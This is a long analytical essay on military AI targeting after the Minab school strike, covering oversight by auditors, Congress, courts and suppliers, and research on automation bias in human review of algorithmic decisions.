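The last failure was that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven, an AI system, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Investigators do not know why the staff expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

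In March, officials had told The New York Times that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. This fits the later account reasonably well. The wrong classification was years old when the site went into Maven with other possible targets, and staff then trusted the software to catch such errors. The site was recommended as a target for the first day, but the published accounts do not establish that an AI system independently chose it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

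Maven recognised objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier cited by Air Force Times. These figures are old, and no public evidence suggests that faulty image recognition put the school on the list.

Outside investigators judged the strike by what US forces could have checked. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding, which is not binding, also covered a strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people.

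### How long could anyone look at each target?

US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. That is one target every 86 seconds. It does not mean that each target got 86 seconds of attention, because planners had chosen many of them in advance and several people could work at once. A better estimate of the time per target is

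t = N × H / T,

where N is the number of reviewers, H the hours each of them works and T the number of targets.

If staff finalised 1,000 targets in three days, each reviewer worked 12 hours a day, and one person in each role had to look at each target, a single commander would have had 36 hours, or just over two minutes per target. Ten lawyers sharing the list would have had about 22 minutes per target.

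Central Command's civilian protection team shrank from ten people to one, which by the same formula would have cut the time it could spend on each target from 22 minutes to two. If the team had reviewed only the 100 targets closest to civilians, ten people would have had 3.6 hours for each, and one person would have had 22 minutes. But choosing those targets from the database might have left out Minab, because the database listed the school as a military site.

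The three days and the 12-hour shifts are guesses, since officials have said only that the order compressed the schedule. Planners also drop some targets, so they probably reviewed more than were struck, which would leave less time for each. But analysts had studied many of the sites years earlier. A reviewer may be able to confirm a recent and thorough file in minutes, but not to discover that an old one is wrong.

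### The April 2026 doctrine

Less than two months after Minab, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it, and NDTV republished the report in June. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, with a person initiating each action. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which amounts to a human on the loop. It also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

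This passage is in a chapter on the future of targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025), a manual on writing doctrine, had introduced a "futures chapter" five months earlier, so the passage probably describes a future direction. It does not by itself authorise any system to start an attack, and autonomous weapons would still need the approvals in Directive 3000.09. But doctrine influences what officers train for and what they ask industry to build.

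Other parts of the document are more cautious. They say that forces must avoid relying too much on AI without human oversight, and that commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tool they use. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not provide any.

When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply is compatible with the chapter, which describes a possible future rather than current practice. But the assurance depends on which decisions count as critical. Approving a strike surely does, but the official did not say whether ranking 1,000 candidate targets does, and that ranking can determine which sites a commander considers.

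The new edition also expands the material on reducing civilian harm. The Air Force has already added requirements on this to its targeting doctrine, according to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026). Carrying out these requirements takes staff, but by September the Pentagon's remaining civilian protection teams had fewer than 20 people.

### A network of agents

On the day Bloomberg's report appeared in June, the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described them as an interoperable network of AI agents that would give commanders better information faster, while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". The announcement did not specify what a commander would have to examine before approving an agent's proposal.

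A network of AI agents could make the chain of command harder to follow. Suppose one agent picks out a building from satellite images, a second looks up its function, a third estimates the civilian harm and a fourth ranks it as a target. If the second agent takes the function from an outdated record, the third will estimate too few civilian deaths and the fourth will rank the building too high. The commander would see three results that appear to agree but all depend on the same outdated record. To judge the proposal, the commander would need to know where each fact came from, how old it was and whether anyone had confirmed it independently.

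Agents could also improve vetting. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. This modest use of AI is sensible because an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, while failing to spot a school can kill more than a hundred people. Palantir has already added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has caught some anomalies.

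Such a check also needs an agreed meaning for the absence of a flag. Some of Central Command's staff trusted Maven to flag old intelligence before Palantir had built this function. Now that it exists, they have more reason to treat an unflagged target as safe, even when the software had no recent image to examine. The display should therefore distinguish between "checked and found nothing" and "could not check", and targets that could not be checked should go back to an analyst before they reach the commander's list.

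## Who can check military AI from outside the chain of command?

The commander who approves a target list answers to the Secretary of Defense, as do the lawyer who advises on it and the analyst who vets it. The team that investigated the Minab school strike also answers to the Secretary, which is why the Secretary's advisers could plan to hold back its report until after an election. To correct a military decision, outsiders need information about what happened and some power to change the decision, and few have both.

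### Secret operations, opaque software

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) why AI makes it harder for outsiders to check military operations. The outer box is classification, which hides the operations from the public. The inner box is the AI model, because even its users cannot readily trace how it reached a result.

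Democracies have long used substitutes for public scrutiny of secret programmes. Members of Congress, inspectors general and government lawyers examine these programmes on the public's behalf and ask officials to justify them. Deeks worries that these substitutes depend on officials who can explain their decisions. If a targeting officer knows only that the software gave a building a score of 0.93, a senator with access to every classified file learns little more than the public does. Secrecy also makes the software harder to understand, because independent researchers, who find many of the faults in commercial models, cannot test classified ones.

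One reply is that a program is easier to examine than a person, because an auditor can run the same image through it a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, but cannot rerun an analyst's judgement. One can also exaggerate how much the AI's own opacity matters, since the basic error behind the Minab strike was in an ordinary database. And publishing how a targeting system works could help an enemy fool it.

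But tests and records help only people who can see them, so given these replies, the main problem is access. The risk of helping an enemy is a reason to keep details from the public, but not from an auditor with a security clearance.

### What the auditors found

GAO works for Congress, so the Secretary cannot dismiss its staff or rewrite its findings. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the Pentagon's policy on "responsible AI". A 2021 memo set out the policy's six tenets: governance, troops' trust in the systems they use, care throughout a product's life, sound requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and a trained workforce. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are guidance, not a binding instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

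GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. It did not judge whether the projects met the tenets. All ten reported taking at least one step towards the governance tenet, but four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Seven expected someone to monitor the system's output continuously after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified risks in operational use and four had not, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

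The four teams that reported no risks may be a greater worry than those that reported some, because a team that has identified a risk has at least looked for one. The uncertainty about monitoring is a bad sign, although some of the projects were at an early stage. Ten projects out of at least 378 cannot show how common these problems are, and the answers date from the summer of 2025.

Both of Deeks's boxes appear in the survey. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force complained that suppliers did not disclose enough about the data or algorithms behind their proprietary models, and the Marine Corps said that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems.

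The Pentagon's own oversight was limited. Its responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest during a reorganisation. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for carrying out its responsible AI policy were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said collaboration could have eased problems they had during that period (Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026)).

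GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, but had done neither by 22 October. GAO cannot order the department to act, so it also asked Congress to consider requiring it to carry out two older recommendations, which call for a clear division of duties for AI collaboration and for an owner and a timeline for identifying the AI workforce (ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*). GAO's audit took two years, during which Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

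### Testers and inspectors general

Two offices inside the Pentagon have some independence because they also report to Congress. Lawmakers created one of them, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, when they doubted that the services would report honestly on their own weapons. A major weapons programme cannot enter full production until the director has reported on its tests. The director can therefore delay a bad weapon and embarrass its sponsors, but cannot forbid the weapon.

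In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's fast purchasing routes, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office's staff warned GAO that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

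Some of the abolished posts may have duplicated work that the services' own testers do. But the senior review of autonomous weapons depends on test results, and the officials who sign have less reason to trust those results if nobody independent has examined them.

The Pentagon's inspector general investigates waste, misconduct and unsafe practices, and can demand documents from any part of the department. In 2020 it audited the protection of AI data and found that several military units and contractors had not applied security controls consistently. It can also investigate the defence secretary, and in December 2025 it criticised Pete Hegseth for sending details of planned strikes in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app, although he had declined to be interviewed.

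The Pentagon inspector general's independence is limited in ways that matter for targeting. The law lets the Secretary of Defense stop an inquiry involving operational plans or intelligence if he considers it necessary for national security, though he must give Congress his reasons. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

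### Congress

Congress can examine classified programmes, summon officials and refuse to fund a system, so it formally has more power than any auditor. But its laws on autonomous weapons mostly require notices and reports.

Congress usually acts through the annual defence authorisation act. The House passed its bill for fiscal year 2027 on 22 July 2026, by 216 votes to 212. A Senate committee approved another version, but an attempt to open debate failed on 14 July, and the full Senate had not returned to the bill by mid-November. Committee staff were then negotiating a compromise. Congress must pass it before 3 January 2027 or the bills expire (Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026)). Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the authorisation bill together with defence spending (Defense Daily's *Kaine*).

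The Senate committee's plan for an autonomous warfare command like Hegseth's is one of the unresolved differences. The plan gives Congress a chance to attach conditions, but its main purpose is to get autonomous weapons into use.

Congress's power to refuse money is strong but very blunt. Because Congress has not passed a full budget, a temporary law that runs until 11 December bars the Pentagon from starting most new programmes. The ban can delay a dangerous targeting program and a better radio alike, for reasons unrelated to either.

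How closely Congress scrutinizes military AI also depends on which party controls it. On 21 September three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they feared the government was putting the adoption of AI ahead of governing it. As members of the minority, they could do little more than write. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is now in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Adam Smith, his likely counterpart in the House, has promised more public testimony and a revived subcommittee for investigations. Oversight may therefore become much tougher in January without any change in the law.

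### What must a commander have known?

Criminal courts act after an attack, and for senior officers they rely on the doctrine of command responsibility. A commander is guilty under it if three things are true:

- subordinates under the commander's effective control committed a war crime;
- the commander knew of the crime or had reason to know of it;
- the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

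Courts have interpreted "reason to know" differently. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although the prosecution had not proved that he ordered them and he had lost contact with many of his units. Later law is more lenient toward commanders. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2001 that a commander must have had information that gave notice of possible crimes, and that failing to seek such information is not enough. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, is stricter than that ruling and covers military commanders who "should have known".

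If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle and kills the passengers, there may be no guilty subordinate, because the operator may have trusted the software in good faith. Human Rights Watch concluded in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that such deaths could leave nobody accountable. Rebecca Crootof accepted in *War Torts* (2016) that nobody might be criminally guilty, and proposed that states pay for serious harm from these weapons even if no individual is proven guilty.

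Other lawyers think existing law can reach further. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that people remain responsible because they decide how to program a weapon and where to use it. An officer who knowingly sends a weapon where it cannot distinguish fighters from civilians can be directly guilty, even if no subordinate committed a crime. Peter Margulies (2017) would use command responsibility to hold commanders responsible for the machine itself, with a duty of "dynamic diligence" to keep checking and adjusting it.

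Responsibility is hardest to judge when the commander did not know about the fault. If testers had reported that the weapon often misidentifies buses as armoured vehicles at dusk, a commander who used it at dusk near a bus route had notice. If nobody had tested it at dusk, the Yugoslav tribunal's standard would probably protect the commander, while a "should have known" standard might not. A rule based only on the information available rewards armies that test less, which is a good argument for Margulies's duty to keep checking. Shrinking the testing office also leaves prosecutors with fewer test reports to use as evidence.

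Civil courts have offered victims little redress. Relatives of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because American law bars suits over the military's combat activities in wartime, and the court extended the same protection to the manufacturers. Iran settled its case at the International Court of Justice in 1996 for $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the families, and the United States did not admit liability.

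### A supplier refuses

American courts moved much faster when the plaintiff was a supplier. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. According to its court filing, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and six months later insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

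On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. His chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Hegseth relied on two statutes, so the company sued in two courts.

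| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of appeals in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First response | Blocked the designation provisionally, 26 March | Refused to suspend it but sped up the case |
| Ruling | Struck the designation down, 27 August | Upheld it by two votes to one, 25 September |

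The California court held that a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith is not an adversary. It also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair procedure. The department kept negotiating with the company after the designation, which the court thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

The Washington judges saw the same events differently, concluding that Hegseth was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements on AI safety. The second statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority applied that word to training a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the motive and even if the company cannot change the model after delivery. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the judges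 treated Hegseth's failure to give the required notice as harmless. When the court earlier refused to suspend the designation, it was reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

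Anthropic claims that Claude "is not ready for safe use" in fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance, according to the California court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. A developer often knows better than its customer where a model fails, which is one reason to give it a veto over such uses. It also stands outside the chain of command and can object before anyone is hurt, which courts and auditors rarely do.

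One objection is that nobody elected Anthropic. American policy allows autonomous weapons that pass the senior review, so the company's terms would have excluded something the government permits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier with control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. A commander can't easily plan a mission around software that may not carry out part of it.

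The objection is stronger against the limit on surveillance than against the limit on weapons. Whether a model can tell a soldier from a farmer is partly an engineering question, so its maker's warning deserves weight. How far a government may watch its citizens is mainly for legislatures and courts to decide, although a company may still decline to help. Thayer accepts that a company can turn down government business. The disagreement is over whether it can sell the product while keeping the limits, and whether the government may respond to a refusal by also barring other contractors from using the product in defence work.

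Even if Anthropic wins, its veto will be a fragile check. A supplier may be unable to see how a classified unit uses its model, and the department can buy another model. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy already calls for models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to prevent vendors from disabling systems in use. A duty to report failures might last longer than a power to refuse, because it leaves the decision with the government. A Senate bill addresses incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

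### Allies and the Geneva talks

Other governments normally see only what the United States shows them, but allies can sometimes insist on more. After the loss of the Tornado in 2003, for example, British investigators examined an American battery and published their findings. Allies can also withhold help. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered American strikes on them illegal. The US Secretary of State called the report false.

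States without such ties depend on treaties. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028 but did not decide its legal force, so it could become a binding protocol or a political declaration that no court can enforce.

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Its members still managed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. In 2011 they failed to agree on cluster munitions, which many states had already banned in a separate treaty without the United States, Russia or China. A majority of states could do the same for autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on them, with Russia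 voting against. A separate treaty could be stricter, but several of the countries building the weapons would probably not join.

Compliance with either kind of agreement would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator to choose its target may look identical to one that selects targets on its own, and a software update can turn one into the other after the inspectors leave. Inspectors would therefore need the software and the records of its use, which governments already hesitate to show their own auditors.

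## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Outsiders can rarely stop a military decision in time, so the officer who reviews the software's output is often the last person able to catch an error. Many civilian laws rely on a reviewer in the same way. In the hypothetical benefits agency, each reviewer missed 10% of the program's errors. Since the 1990s, researchers have measured how people perform at this task, and have often found that they miss a much larger share.

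### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Researchers divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into omission errors, where people miss problems the machine did not flag, and commission errors, where they follow its wrong advice despite having better information.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The volunteers were 80 students, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's NASA report *Automation* gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

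The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Of 100 events that needed a response, the computer failed to announce six. Students with the computer missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the computer gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the computer was not, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%.

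The students underestimated the computer's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

The computer still raised the average score from about 84 correct responses to 89. By subtraction, it added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and removed about six on the 12 where it was wrong. It therefore did more good than harm only if an error on those 12 events was less than 1.8 times as harmful as an error on the others. A benefits program that speeds up thousands of simple claims could do more harm than good if its rare mistakes leave people without rent money.

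These students had practised for only ten minutes, but experience does not reliably protect reviewers against a machine's errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong advice from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

### Aircraft, teachers and diagnoses

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the participant then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

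People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching answers after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But many participants had good reason to take advice, because on average they had classified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, about what they would have achieved by guessing.

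*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets also gave more weight to an extensively tested adviser, as a good reviewer should, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

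Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment cannot show that it does. The cadets had volunteered, they took the survey three years after the public did, and they were already better at the task, identifying 77% of practice aircraft correctly compared with the public's 52%. The 8.3% and 18.2% figures are adjusted for practice scores but not for the three-year gap, during which many people became familiar with AI.

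Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably too high. It seems to include people who kept their answer because the advice agreed with it, since the number of trials roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from an expert. They could still have deferred too much to both, so the result does not show that they caught the errors.

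A second study varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype of the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It is a serious problem for human review, because reviewers who correct errors more often for some groups than for others can make an even-handed program unfair.

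In the third study, 1,345 civil servants showed no selective adherence. They took part shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, where public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. If so, this awareness may fade as officials forget the scandal or new staff replace them.

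Language models may be harder to review than a program that only gives a score, because they can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a language model. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The trial was small and the cases were artificial, but it suggests that a general course on AI is not enough to ensure that reviewers catch a model's errors.

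### What do 41 policies assume?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

An agency can easily evade a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official sign off on whatever the program outputs. Letting officials override an algorithm often makes results worse, because people tend to override it in the wrong cases, as judges often do with risk scores. People also accept wrong results. Police in London thought live facial recognition matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

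The policies that require "meaningful" involvement do not define it, but Green identifies three common conditions. Reviewers must be able to disagree with the program, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information. Most officials in high-stakes decisions can already disagree. Explanations are meant to help them understand the program, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more. Automation bias persists even when people are trained and told to check the program's output.

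Green concludes that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them, and that giving them the job makes bad tools look acceptable. An agency can promote a program as more accurate than its staff and then, when critics point to the program's errors, promise that the staff will correct them. Both claims can be true only if the staff make different mistakes from the program and can recognise the cases where they know better.

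He would require an agency to show in writing, before using the program, that the use does not violate basic rights, that the program is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not need more human discretion than the program allows. A trustworthy program could make most decisions that need little discretion. If the program is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless experiments show that the program improves their decisions.

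These experiments would start with members of the public, because those tests are quick and cheap, then move to the officials who will use the program. The agency would then publish its case, and an elected body or a public comment procedure would have to approve it. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar procedure for surveillance technology in 2018. Like the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons, Green's plan requires evidence before use, but the people who approve the program would not work for the agency that wants it.

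One difficulty with Green's plan is that it puts the burden of proof on the new program. Unaided officials also make biased and inconsistent decisions, and an agency could reject a better program because nobody had tested the officials as strictly. Running the same tests on the officials' unaided decisions would address this. A council's approval could also make a bad program look acceptable, just as a human reviewer can, so the plan depends more on the quality of the evidence than on the council's vote.

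Supporters of human review can argue that it fails when agencies design it badly. Green himself cites some evidence for this from an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He accepts that better design may help and that nobody knows how much.

But his basic objection is that agencies buy a program because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. This objection is strong when the reviewer has only the data the program used, but weaker when the reviewer can learn something new, for example by calling the claimant's employer. He adds that even perfect error correction would not make an unjust use of a program acceptable.

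### Several jobs for one person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price list different jobs that a person in the loop might have. They argue that policymakers should decide which one they want done, because each needs different conditions. The table applies some of these jobs to the benefits agency.

| Job | What the official needs | A sign that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | Independent information, time and the power to change the result | The official catches wrong proposals and leaves right ones alone |
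| Take over in a breakdown | Regular practice without the program | Urgent payments continue during a drill |
| Give reasons | Access to the grounds for the decision | Claimants understand the reasons well enough to contest them |
| Show respect | Direct contact with the claimant | Claimants report that someone listened |
| Slow the process | The power to hold a case | Staff find problems before a suspension takes effect |
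| Take responsibility | Control over the outcome | Any blame matches what the official could have changed |

These jobs can conflict. An official who spends an hour listening to one claimant may leave three other cases unread. A caseworker who explains a wrong decision persuasively can discourage the claimant from appealing.

The last job is the easiest to abuse. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash to protect the people inside. This person instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest operator.

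One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made mistakes, but they had little practice at flying by hand because of automation, and they had to take over in an emergency. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado were in a similar position, since the army had trained them to trust the system.

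Green describes the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have checked the match, but their chief had chosen to use a system that needed checking almost every time.

Blaming the reviewer is sometimes fair, for example if the reviewer had the evidence and enough time to read it but signed without doing so. The agency can check by giving the same case to several of the reviewer's colleagues under the same conditions. If most of them miss the error too, the agency should look first at the software, the screen and the workload.

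### Which remedies have researchers tested?

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who used the same flight simulator alone or in pairs. Adding a second person had no measurable effect on either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify the computer's instructions had no measurable effect either, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the result may not apply to a reviewer with no other work.

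Teaching students about omission and commission errors worked better. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training. The lesson did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because a warning about bad advice doesn't help when the machine gives no advice.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. An agency therefore can't assume that threatening its reviewers would make them more careful.

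A more promising remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the program's. Green cites Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and his own work with Yiling Chen as evidence that this can help, because the reviewer has to examine the case first. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The aircraft experiments cannot show whether recording a judgement first helps, because every participant answered before seeing the advice. In a benefits office, reviewers would have to work through the whole file before recording a judgement, so they may have time to do this only for the most serious cases.

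Real errors are rare, which makes them easier to miss, and planted test cases deal with this problem. In a laboratory search task by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports therefore insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, both to check how attentive the screeners are and to give them more to find.

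Planted errors might also counter automation bias. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors from automation bias with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Planted cases must never affect a real claimant, and they have to look real, or reviewers will learn to spot them and check the other cases less carefully.

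A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, which is part of the case for limiting reviewers' workload. A limit gives reviewers time to check but doesn't ensure that they do, so it probably works best with planted cases.

Feedback on outcomes should help reviewers learn when to trust the program, but it can also mislead them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often abandoned it even when it was more accurate than they were. An agency should show reviewers the program's record and their own over many cases, not just the program's worst failures. These records should include randomly checked cases, because a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit may never appeal.

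### What would an agency have to measure?

The share of proposals that reviewers overturn is very weak evidence of how well they catch errors. A reviewer who agrees with the program 98% of the time may be careless, or the program may be very good. Forcing reviewers to overturn more proposals could add errors.

The agency needs two separate rates. Let p be the share of the program's proposals that are wrong, h the share of wrong proposals that reviewers correct, and f the share of right proposals that they wrongly overturn. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

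p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f.

Without review it would be p, so reviewers reduce the number of errors only if

ph > (1 − p)f.

Suppose, as before, that the agency's 400 escalated cases include 40 errors. Reviewers who correct 60% of them remove 24. If they also overturn 5% of the 360 correct proposals, they add 18 errors, so the day's reviews reduce the total by only six. If they overturn more than 6.7%, they add more errors than they remove. The agency should then weight the errors by the harm they do, because wrongly stopping a payment usually does more harm than wrongly continuing one for another week.

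To measure h and f, the agency needs cases with known answers, such as old claims that a panel has investigated thoroughly. Some should come with a wrong proposal and others with a right one. If each of the 17 reviewers received one planted error a day, the agency would have about 100 results after six working days. If reviewers caught 60 of the 100 errors, the true rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Judging one reviewer with the same precision would take about five months, so these tests are more useful for checking whether the review system works than for ranking staff.

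Evaluating human review also requires two comparisons. The first compares the program's decisions alone with the decisions after review, which shows what the reviewers add. The second compares officials who see the program's proposal with officials who judge the same files without it, which shows what the program adds. Even if reviewers improve on the program's decisions, the program may not improve on officials working without it, because the reviewers may only be correcting errors that it introduced.

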